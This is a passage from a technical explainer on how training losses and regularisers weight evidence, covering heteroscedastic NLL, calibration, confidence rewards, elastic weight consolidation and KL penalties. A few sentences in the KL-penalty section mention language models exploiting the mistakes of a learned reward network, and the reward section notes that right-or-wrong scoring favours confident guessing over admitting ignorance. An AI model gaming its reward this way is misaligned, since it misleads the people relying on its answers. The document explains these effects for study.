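Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the software treats the bracketed factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing it. The push on the mean becomes (y − μ)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same push as squared error. At β = 0.5, which the researchers recommend as a starting point, an error of 2 at σ = 4 produces a push of 0.5.

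With β = 0.5, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the sliding-object task and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm. Squared error gave 0.0068 and 0.00103 on the same tasks. But squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 of the standard regression datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary NLL. Predicting a variance still reduced accuracy somewhat, and β-NLL only partly corrected this.

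The NLL can also make results erratic. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained networks on six datasets, using 10 to 2,000 examples and repeating each run 50 times. For networks with a variance output, results sometimes became much less steady at intermediate sizes, although they should become steadier with more data. At the worst point on one dataset, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average run. Switching to β-NLL removed much of the irregularity. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss contributes to it, though they don't claim to have the full mechanism.

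The failure doesn't always appear. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained modern networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data until the mean stopped improving. Networks trained with the ordinary NLL had an average error at most about 7% higher than that of networks with a constant variance, and sometimes lower. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the network had finished learning the mean. Early stopping can't explain the failure on the sine curve, where the network still hadn't learned the mean after 10 million updates. However, Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates helped on the sine curve, so the failure probably depends on the network and its settings as well as on the loss.

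### Memorised points drive the variance to zero

Jordahn and colleagues found a different fault in almost all their large networks. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Once its training errors reach zero, the loss gradient always pushes the variance down, with a strength of 1/(2σ²). This strength grows as the variance shrinks, from 50 at a variance of 0.01 to 5,000 at 0.0001.

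The errors don't vanish on new data. If the network predicts σ = 0.1 and is off by 1, its NLL is ln 0.1 + 1/0.02, or about 47.7, whereas a σ of 1, matching the error, would have given 0.5. When Jordahn and colleagues tested an ordinary NLL network on predicting a molecular energy level, its NLL averaged 281 on new molecules. Multiplying all its variances by a single constant, fitted on data held out from training, lowered the average to −1.94. (The NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.) In a test on estimating age from faces, the same correction lowered the average from 27.4 to 3.37. Often the networks ranked their predictions correctly by certainty, and only the scale of the variances was wrong. The correction made little difference on the tabular data, probably because training had stopped before the networks memorised their examples.

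A Kalman filter that used this near-zero variance as the variance of its forecast would underweight new measurements. If the network continues training on new examples, however, the variance serves as the assumed noise in the data, and a small value makes the network overreact to errors. At σ = 0.1, an error of 1 counts 100 times as much as it would at σ = 1.

### Protecting the mean from the variance

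Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, proposed that adding a variance output should never make the predicted mean less accurate, and they call a network that meets this condition faithful. They guarantee it with two changes to the gradients. They multiply the mean's gradient by σ², which cancels the division by σ² and leaves the plain error, and they stop the variance's gradient from reaching the layers that both outputs share. The part of the network that predicts the mean then receives exactly the same updates as a network trained on squared error alone.

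On a dataset of yacht designs, the typical error of the predicted mean was 0.657 with the ordinary NLL and 0.0226 with faithful training, the same as with squared error. Making only one of faithful training's two changes left a much larger error, 0.135 or 0.454. The faithful network's mean was best or tied for best on all 11 datasets, compared with seven for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and one for the ordinary NLL. However, the guarantee means that a faithful network can never predict the mean better than the same network trained with squared error, whereas a network trained with β-NLL occasionally does.

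Jordahn and colleagues explain that when the variance's gradient is blocked, the shared layers learn only what helps to predict the mean and may discard what is needed to predict the noise. Even after rescaling, the faithful network had a worse NLL than the ordinary one on most of their molecular tasks. They instead train a network for the mean alone, freeze it, and fit simple variance predictors to several of its intermediate layers, using held-out data because the network hasn't memorised those points. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks, though β-NLL did better on house prices. On one task, 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough.

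As a compromise, *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains the mean on squared error and lets a tenth of the gradient from the variance's loss reach the shared layers. The test was to predict how chemicals mix within airborne particles, with the system also choosing which examples to label next. With the paper's own selection rule, the method explained 76.2% of the variation, compared with 74.2% for faithful training, 73.0% for the ordinary NLL and 71.4% for β-NLL at 0.5. With randomly chosen examples, it explained 73.1%, and the ordinary NLL explained 73.0%. Most of its advantage over the ordinary NLL therefore came from combining the loss with that selection rule.

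Another approach is to have the network predict μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) does. The gradient for μ/σ² is then the plain error, with no division by the variance. Jordahn and colleagues found that this did about as well as the ordinary NLL, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiment it was the worst option under most selection rules.

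*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the weighting, so that uncertain examples count for more. It studies data in which some values are rare, such as photographs of very old people in a collection for estimating age. Networks tend to fit these examples badly, so the NLL gives them the weakest signal. The paper's loss, DUO, multiplies the error by 1 + wσ, where w is larger for rarer values. Combined with a second technique that reshapes the network's internal features, DUO achieved the best results on two of three accuracy measures for rare values in three datasets. But σ grows with real noise as well as with difficulty, so DUO would amplify the noise in data whose rare values are also badly measured.

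The table shows how much an error of 2 counts under each loss.

| Loss | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 2 | 0.125 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half squared error, faithful training, or β-NLL with β = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DUO, with w = 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

### Confident mistakes in classification

A classifier predicts a category, so its error depends on how much probability it gave to the correct one. With two categories, the network outputs a single number z, called the logit, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and 6.9 gives 99.9%.

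The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. With two categories, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of category 1 and y is 1 if the label is category 1 and 0 otherwise. If the network is 99.9% sure of category 1 and the label is category 0, the gradient is 0.999, close to its upper limit of 1.

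If the loss is half the squared error between p and y, its gradient for the logit is (p − y) × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0 or 1, because a change in the logit then hardly moves the probability. For the same mistake, the gradient is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the example has about a thousandth of the influence it had under the previous loss.

The difference builds up over training. Suppose each update moves the logit by a tenth of the gradient, and the network sees only this example. With cross-entropy, the network takes about 80 updates to go from 99.9% to 50%. With half the squared error as the loss, it takes about 10,000. Starting confidence still matters under cross-entropy. A network that starts out 99.9999% sure has a logit of 13.8, twice as far from zero as at 99.9%, and it takes nearly 150 updates because the gradient can't exceed 1.

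### Bad labels and valid surprises

A small gradient for confident mistakes is sometimes useful. Large datasets contain wrong labels, and a network that has learned the general pattern will confidently disagree with many of them. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, rising from 6.9 when the network gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.1% to 13.8 at 0.0001%. A few bad labels can therefore account for much of the total loss, and the network will eventually memorise them. Half the squared error never exceeds 0.5. Its gradient peaks at about 0.15, when the labelled answer has a probability of one-third, and falls towards zero as that probability drops further.

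The loss is computed only from the prediction and the label, so it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model failed to predict. If a network assigns a probability close to 1 to a malignant tumour and the scan is labelled benign, the label may be a clerical error, or the scan may show a rare benign growth that resembles cancer. A bounded loss gives both cases almost no weight, which does harm when the prediction is wrong, as the gate on a navigation filter does.

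*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) uses an intermediate loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p here is the probability of the labelled answer and q lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^q. At q = 0.7, the mistake above would have a gradient of about 0.008. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, so choosing q means judging how often a label the model considers very unlikely is correct.

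Regression has similar options. *Halo* (2026), a study of forecasting, presents the Gaussian NLL alongside one based on the Laplace distribution, ln b + |y − μ|/b, where b measures the spread. The gradient of the Laplace loss is 1/b whatever the size of the error. A loss based on the Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values, has a smaller gradient for very large errors than for moderate ones. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the gradient for an error e is 4e/(3 + e²), which is 1 for an error of 1, about 1.14 for an error of 2, and 0.39 for an error of 10. In Seitzer and colleagues' robot-arm task, a model trained with a Student's t loss gave the observed data a higher likelihood than one trained with β-NLL, but it predicted the mean less accurately, with a typical error of 0.00117 compared with 0.00096.

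### Confidence that keeps growing

Cross-entropy also pushes a network to become more confident in answers it already gets right. The gradient for a correct answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer, so it shrinks as confidence grows but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which raises its confidence from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%. On new examples, some of its confident answers will be wrong. Similarly, a regression model's predicted variance can shrink to zero on points it has memorised.

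Guo and colleagues observed the effect in an image classifier with 100 categories. Late in training, its cross-entropy on new images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. Engineers who choose a network for its accuracy therefore tend to train it past the point where its confidence is reliable. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, limits the size of the logits.

Label smoothing removes the incentive for extreme confidence by changing the targets. With two categories and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct answer is 0.95 instead of 1. If the network is 99.9% sure of a correct answer, the gradient now lowers its confidence, with a magnitude of 0.049. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that this can improve calibration. But the output that minimizes expected loss is no longer the true probability. If an answer is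 correct 90% of the time, expected loss is lowest when the network assigns it a probability of 86%.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so examples that the network already classifies well receive less weight. Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) for images in which easy background regions far outnumber the objects. At γ = 2, a correct prediction made with 90% confidence has a gradient of 0.003, compared with 0.1 under cross-entropy, while a confident mistake keeps a gradient of about 1. Training therefore does little to raise the network's confidence from 90% to 99.9%. Mukhoti and colleagues reported better calibration in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020).

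Focal loss biases a network towards lower confidence more than label smoothing does. At γ = 2, if an answer is correct 90% of the time, the expected focal loss is lowest when the network assigns it a probability of about 69%. This may roughly cancel the overconfidence of a network that has memorised its training data, but it will make a network that hasn't underconfident.

### Rewards that ignore stated doubt

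Developers train many language models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or factual questions, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.6 whether the model says it is certain, says it is 60% sure, or states no confidence. Training therefore does nothing to make stated confidence match accuracy. Guessing also scores better than admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" scores 0, while even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05.

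One solution, proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p exceeds 0.75. This gives the model a reason to abstain when its confidence is below the threshold, but no reason to report exactly how confident it is.

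Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward the stated number itself in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. For the answer with a 60% chance, claiming certainty has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while stating 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

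A model that reports its true probability p of being right earns an average reward of p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing its most likely answer. It also earns more if it distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. If p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.3 for the other half, reporting those values earns 0.45 on average. Reporting 0.6 every time would be perfectly calibrated but would earn only 0.36.

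The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the reward in the same way could favour deliberately wrong answers. At p = 0.6, a model that stated its confidence accurately would receive an average reward of 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07. It could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The proof that the reward favours both accuracy and calibration therefore requires a bounded scoring rule. In the experiments, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it substantially without loss of accuracy, including on types of question outside the training set. The reward scores the confidence that a model states with a finished answer. The experiments did not measure whether the model would revise that confidence by the right amount after reading something new.

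### Predictive coding networks

The losses so far score errors only at a network's output. Predictive coding networks, which come from the theories of the brain described earlier, have a prediction error at every layer. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below it. The network first adjusts its activities to reduce the errors, and then adjusts the connections between layers. According to the review by Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, the quantity that the network minimises is, up to a constant, the sum over layers of

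error²/σ² + ln σ²

This is twice the Gaussian NLL, applied to each layer separately. The precision 1/σ² sets how much a layer's errors affect both the network's current interpretation of an input and what it learns.

In practice most researchers set every precision to 1, which treats the errors of all layers as equally reliable. Under certain conditions the network then calculates the same gradients as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Learning the precisions instead could let the network discount noisy signals, but it could also cause the problem that Seitzer and colleagues found in each layer, since a layer that predicts badly would acquire a large variance and learn less.

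Early tests of precision weighting were small. Ofner, Ratul and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Coding, Precision and Natural Gradients*, trained a one-layer network on inputs and targets that each had a noise variance of 2. Only the version that weighted its errors by precision learned the correct total variance of 4. Millidge and colleagues noted in their review that hardly anyone had studied learned precision in large networks.

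Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, built networks in which every unit stores both an estimate and its precision. When an error arrives from the layer below, and the connection between the two units has a strength of 1, the unit moves its estimate by a fraction

precision of the prediction below / (precision of the unit's own estimate + precision of the prediction below)

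of the error. This is the gain formula from the thermometer example. It gives the new estimate in a single pass, whereas a standard predictive coding network approaches it in many small steps.

The researchers compared the method with backpropagation and with a standard predictive coding network on FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

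| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Precision fixed at 1 | Inferred precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 128 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

The new network avoided most of the standard one's collapse at eight layers, though backpropagation still did slightly better. In another test, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels of five of the ten categories without resetting the new network's precisions. The new network recovered from each change faster than the other two. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of precision, because the new network also calculates its estimates differently from the standard one.

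In these main tests the precisions, like those in a Kalman filter, did not depend on the size of the errors. Baskakovs and colleagues also tested a version in which each unit has a companion that tracks squared errors and lowers the unit's precision when they are unexpectedly large. Six-layer networks with and without companions both learned to separate points on interlocking spirals within 20 rounds of training. With 16 layers, the network with fixed precision did better. The companions had kept the weighted errors more stable, but the precisions had grown by several orders of magnitude, and by different amounts in different layers. Baskakovs and colleagues have not yet found a rule for changing the connections that works despite this imbalance.

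## Regularisation as a pull towards earlier beliefs

Besides correcting errors, training often uses regularisation, which pulls the model towards values that developers chose before seeing the new data. Those values may be zero, the parameters of an earlier version of the network, or the answers that version gave. The stronger the pull, the more new data it takes to change the result, so regularisation acts like the prior in Bayes' rule.

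### How many observations a penalty is worth

Suppose a system has an old estimate μ₀ of some quantity and receives n new observations with an average of ȳ. A quadratic penalty of strength λ adds a cost for moving away from the old estimate:

loss = ½ Σ (yᵢ − μ)² + ½ λ (μ − μ₀)²

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when n(ȳ − μ) = λ(μ − μ₀). Rearranging gives

μ = μ₀ + n/(n + λ) × (ȳ − μ₀)

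The gain is n/(n + λ), so the penalty carries as much weight as λ observations. With λ = 100 and 25 new observations, the estimate moves 25/125, or 20%, of the way to their average. Moving it halfway would take 100 observations, and moving it 90% of the way would take 900.

A quadratic penalty with weight λ is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on the old value. If each observation has noise variance r, the prior's variance is r/λ. A weight of 100 is therefore correct when the old estimate is as reliable as the average of 100 observations.

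The thermometer from earlier has a noise variance of 4, so the average of 25 readings has an error variance of 4/25 = 0.16. If the old estimate is off by 0.2 degrees, which is typical for an average of 100 readings, the penalised estimate has an expected squared error of 0.8² × 0.2² + 0.2² × 0.16, or about 0.032. This is a fifth of the error from using the new readings alone. But if someone has turned on the heating and the old estimate is now 2 degrees too low, the expected squared error is about 2.57, or 16 times the error from the new readings alone. In this example the penalty helps only if the old estimate is within about half a degree of the truth. The penalty suits small, noisy datasets and quantities that have stayed the same, but it causes underweighting when the old estimate is less reliable than λ implies.

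Training software often minimises the average error instead of the sum, which makes the gain 1/(1 + λ), whatever the number of observations. With λ = 4, the estimate moves 20% of the way to the new average whether there are 25 observations or 25 million. To keep the belief weight constant, a developer has to make λ inversely proportional to the number of observations.

### Weight decay and confidence

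Weight decay is a quadratic penalty centred on zero, applied to all or most of a network's parameters. It limits the growing confidence that cross-entropy encourages. Suppose a classifier has a single parameter w, which is also its logit, and already classifies every training example correctly. With a penalty of ½λw² added to the average cross-entropy, w stops growing where

1 − p = λw

and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. At λ = 0.0001 the classifier ends up 99.9% confident, at λ = 0.01 about 97%, and at λ = 0.1 about 84%. It gives the same answers in all three cases. If 84% of those answers turn out to be correct on new examples, only the strongest penalty leaves it calibrated.

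Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer image classifier and found that increasing it kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. Calibration worsened slightly at the strongest setting, which they thought might be because the decay was interfering with training. Less decay can also improve calibration. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) studies graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them and are often not confident enough. Reducing the decay on the last layer raised their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while changing it throughout the network was less effective and lowered accuracy.

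A weight decay setting that gives good calibration on existing data can still make a network slow to learn something new. Suppose a hospital adds a new test to a diagnostic classifier, and the parameter for a positive result starts at zero. For each of the first 25 patients who test positive, the other evidence gives even odds of disease, and all 25 have it. The uniform prior from the coin example would give the next such patient a 26/27, or 96%, probability of disease. With a penalty of λ = 10 on the summed loss, the classifier gives only 69%. Checking calibration on earlier patients would not reveal this, because none of them had taken the test.

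Whether 69% is too low depends on the test. A penalty of 10 on a logit corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.32, which implies that most results change the odds by a factor of less than 1.4. That may be reasonable for a typical item in a medical record but badly wrong for a good diagnostic test.

Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their previous values. If fitting new data requires moving a parameter from 2.2 to −2.2, decay helps the change until the parameter reaches zero and then resists it. Decay during initial training can therefore make a network easier to change later.

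Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. The models that learned the new tasks best were trained with more decay than the usual setting of 0.1. For one model with a billion parameters and an unusually long initial training run, 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest that decay reduces overfitting and keeps the model's internal features easier to reuse. They measured performance on the new tasks, which doesn't show whether the models gave each new example the right weight.

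### Elastic weight consolidation

When a network trains on one task and then another, it often loses the ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A quadratic penalty centred on the old parameters can prevent this, but if it is equally strong for every parameter, it may also prevent the network from learning the new task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes the penalty stronger for the parameters that mattered most to the old task:

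loss = loss on new task + ½ λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value after the old task, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the network's predictions change when the parameter changes. Fᵢ serves as an estimate of precision because, if a small change in a parameter would spoil the old predictions, the old data must have determined its value precisely.

Suppose the new task's loss for each parameter is half the squared distance between the parameter and its best value for the new task. A parameter with λF = 9 moves 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the way to that value, while one with λF = 0.1 moves 91% of the way. The network therefore learns the new task mostly through parameters that the old task hardly used.

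The researchers tested this on handwritten digit recognition, where they created each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With no penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With a uniform penalty, it remembered the first task much better but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second without forgetting the first. They also trained a single network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total score across the ten games stayed below 1 without EWC, but with EWC the network learned to play several games.

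These results depend on a good estimate of precision. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) explains that EWC approximates the true posterior with a Gaussian, which tends to be too narrow when data are limited and therefore overconfident about the old parameters. In the exact derivation, the strength λ would equal the number of old examples, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat it as an adjustable setting, which lets developers compensate.

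The estimated precision can also be far too low. Many implementations calculate F from the squared gradients of the loss on the old examples, and those gradients are tiny when the network already predicts an example well. With two categories, an example that the network gets right with 99% confidence contributes a squared logit gradient of 0.01², while one it predicts with 50% confidence contributes 0.5², or 2,500 times as much. The penalty therefore gives the least protection to the network's most confident correct predictions. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) calculated F partway through training, because calculating it after training had finished made the penalty only about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss, which was too small to have an effect.

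*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) removes the imbalance by dividing each old example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the network's output. This raised accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). It also stopped mislabelled or corrupted examples, which have large gradients, from dominating the penalty.

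### Penalties that add up over many tasks

EWC adds another penalty after each task. If every task contributes the same F, the total after k tasks is kF, and it grows without limit. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, note that this can hold the parameters so tightly that the network struggles to learn new tasks. Their version, online EWC, keeps a single running total and multiplies it by a decay factor γ before adding each new task:

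new total = γ × old total + F

With γ = 0.9, the total approaches F/(1 − 0.9) = 10F, or ten times one task's penalty. The loss for the next task multiplies this total by γ again, so its penalty never exceeds 9F. The table shows how far a parameter would move towards the value that suits the next task if all tasks count equally and λ is 1.

| Tasks already learned | Total penalty, plain sum | Movement on next task | Stored total, γ = 0.9 | Movement on next task |
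|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1F | 50% | 1F | 53% |
| 10 | 10F | 9.1% | 6.5F | 15% |
| 100 | 100F | 1.0% | 10F | 10% |

The plain sum behaves like the Kalman filter that assumed no change and had a gain of 1/n. It is correct if one set of parameters is best for every task and each task gives a noisy indication of that set. If the best parameters change over time, the network will underweight recent tasks more and more. The decay factor avoids this, but it makes the network gradually forget old tasks. Some researchers still prefer not to decay old tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a study of how much a model can retain, uses online EWC with γ = 1, which is the plain sum.

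Huszár found a further problem in the original method, which centres each task's penalty on the parameters the network had when that task ended. Suppose task A favours a value of 0, task B favours 10, and each is worth 100 observations. After both tasks, the parameter will be at 5. The two penalties, centred on 0 and 5, have a combined centre of 2.5, so task A counts three times as much as task B because the value of 5 already reflects task A. A single penalty of 200 centred on 5 would weight both tasks equally. Huszár adds that developers who tune λ separately for each task may cancel the bias without noticing.

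### Loss of plasticity

A network can become less able to learn even when no penalty holds it near its old parameters, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike a strong prior, it affects learning about subjects on which the network has no earlier belief. It also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which old knowledge disappears but new learning may go well. Developers can weaken an EWC penalty by lowering λ, but no single setting restores lost plasticity.

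Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

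At first, practice on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. The effect was small, so the researchers had to smooth their measurements to estimate when it began. Their fitted formula is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

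where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token training periods before the decline starts. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this is close to a 2025 result by Springer and others, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The formula extends well beyond the sizes they tested, however, and Springer's models were trained on an unchanging mixture of text.

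Abrupt changes in the data are one possible cause of plasticity loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is less severe when the data change gradually. But abrupt changes aren't necessary, because three of the smaller language models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a mix of all eight languages. The largest of the three fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens with mixed languages, compared with 320 billion without mixing.

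Nobody has found a single cause. In some of the models, parameters grew larger, many internal units became almost inactive, or parts of the attention mechanism (which selects the relevant words in a text) stopped being selective. None of these changes matched the decline in every model. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation in which early tasks move the parameters into a restricted region and later gradients point only along it, so ordinary training cannot move them out. Proposed remedies include resetting inactive units and stronger weight decay, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest partly because of Han and colleagues' results.

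### The KL penalty in fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise changes in its answers instead of changes in its parameters. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the original, or reference, model's probability, the divergence is

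KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. The best possible result has an exact formula:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets KL-penalised training as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and the exponential of reward/β is the evidence, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

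Suppose the reference model prefers answer A to answer B by 99 to 1, but B earns a higher reward. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the log-odds of B as −ln 99 (about −4.6) plus the difference in reward divided by β. B therefore becomes the more likely answer only if its reward is higher by more than about 4.6β, and it reaches 99 to 1 at a difference of about 9.2β. If B's reward is higher by 1, the best model gives B a probability of 7% when β = 0.5, 60% when β = 0.2 and more than 99% when β = 0.1.

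Training for longer brings the model closer to the best result for a given β, but it does not change these figures. The reference model keeps the same influence however many answers the software scores, as in the averaged loss above. The penalty also depends only on the reference model's probabilities, not on how much data supported them. A preference of 99 to 1 counts equally whether the reference model learned it from thousands of documents or a handful.

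A strong penalty makes sense when the reward is unreliable. The reward often comes from another network that imitates human ratings, and a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Korbak and Perez explain that with no penalty, maximising reward makes the model concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same result in small simulated models with a very weak penalty, where nearly all outputs became valid but variety almost disappeared. Staying close to the reference model also limits forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task.

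If the reference model is overconfident, however, the penalty can prevent learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies reference models that choose continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution. When the new and reference distributions have the same variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the penalty for the same shift in the mean 100 times as large. The researchers fixed a reference model's average action at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and varied only its variance. As the variance shrank, learning slowed, became unstable or stopped.

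The penalty can also become too restrictive during a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as a language model moved away from its reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates became smaller. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. In the example with β = 0.5, this would raise the best probability of answer B from 7% to 36% after one replacement and 80% after two, if training converged each time. Other developers omit the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

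In theory, replacing the reference has the same effect as dividing β by 2, then 3, and so on. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two. Weakening the penalty this way worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference worked best. The researchers think this is because a recent reference keeps the model close to answers that the reward network can score accurately.

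### Posterior collapse

The last kind of pull acts on a network's interpretation of each observation. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change. Many world models describe the situation with a latent state, a compact set of numbers inferred by the network. At each step, one part of the network predicts the latent state from earlier states and actions, and this prediction is the prior. Another part, the encoder, also uses the new observation to infer the state, and this estimate is the posterior. Training rewards the model for reconstructing the observation from the posterior but penalises the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. The penalty therefore pulls the state inferred with the observation towards the state predicted without it.

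If the pull is too strong, the posterior equals the prior regardless of the observation. This is called posterior collapse, and it amounts to a gain of zero. Researchers have mostly studied it in variational autoencoders, which have the same structure but a fixed prior and no sequence of events.

The simplest version is probabilistic principal component analysis, in which every relationship is linear. Suppose one feature of the data is x = wz + noise, where z is the latent state, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the noise has variance σ². If the data have a variance of v, the best fit explains whatever the noise does not, so w² = v − σ². The model's best reconstruction of an observation x is then

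reconstruction = (1 − σ²/v) × x

This is the Kalman gain again, because w² is the variance the model predicts before the observation and v is that variance plus the noise variance. With v = 4, the gain is 0.75 when σ² = 1 and 0.5 when σ² = 2. It falls to zero when σ² = 4, because the assumed noise then accounts for all the variation in the data, so the model sets w to zero and does not use the latent state.

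A gain of zero is correct if the feature is pure noise. But developers often fix σ² in advance, and if they choose 4 when the true noise variance is 1, the model will treat a real signal with a variance of 3 as noise. This error comes from overestimating the noise, as in the filter that assumed r = 100, rather than from an overconfident forecast.

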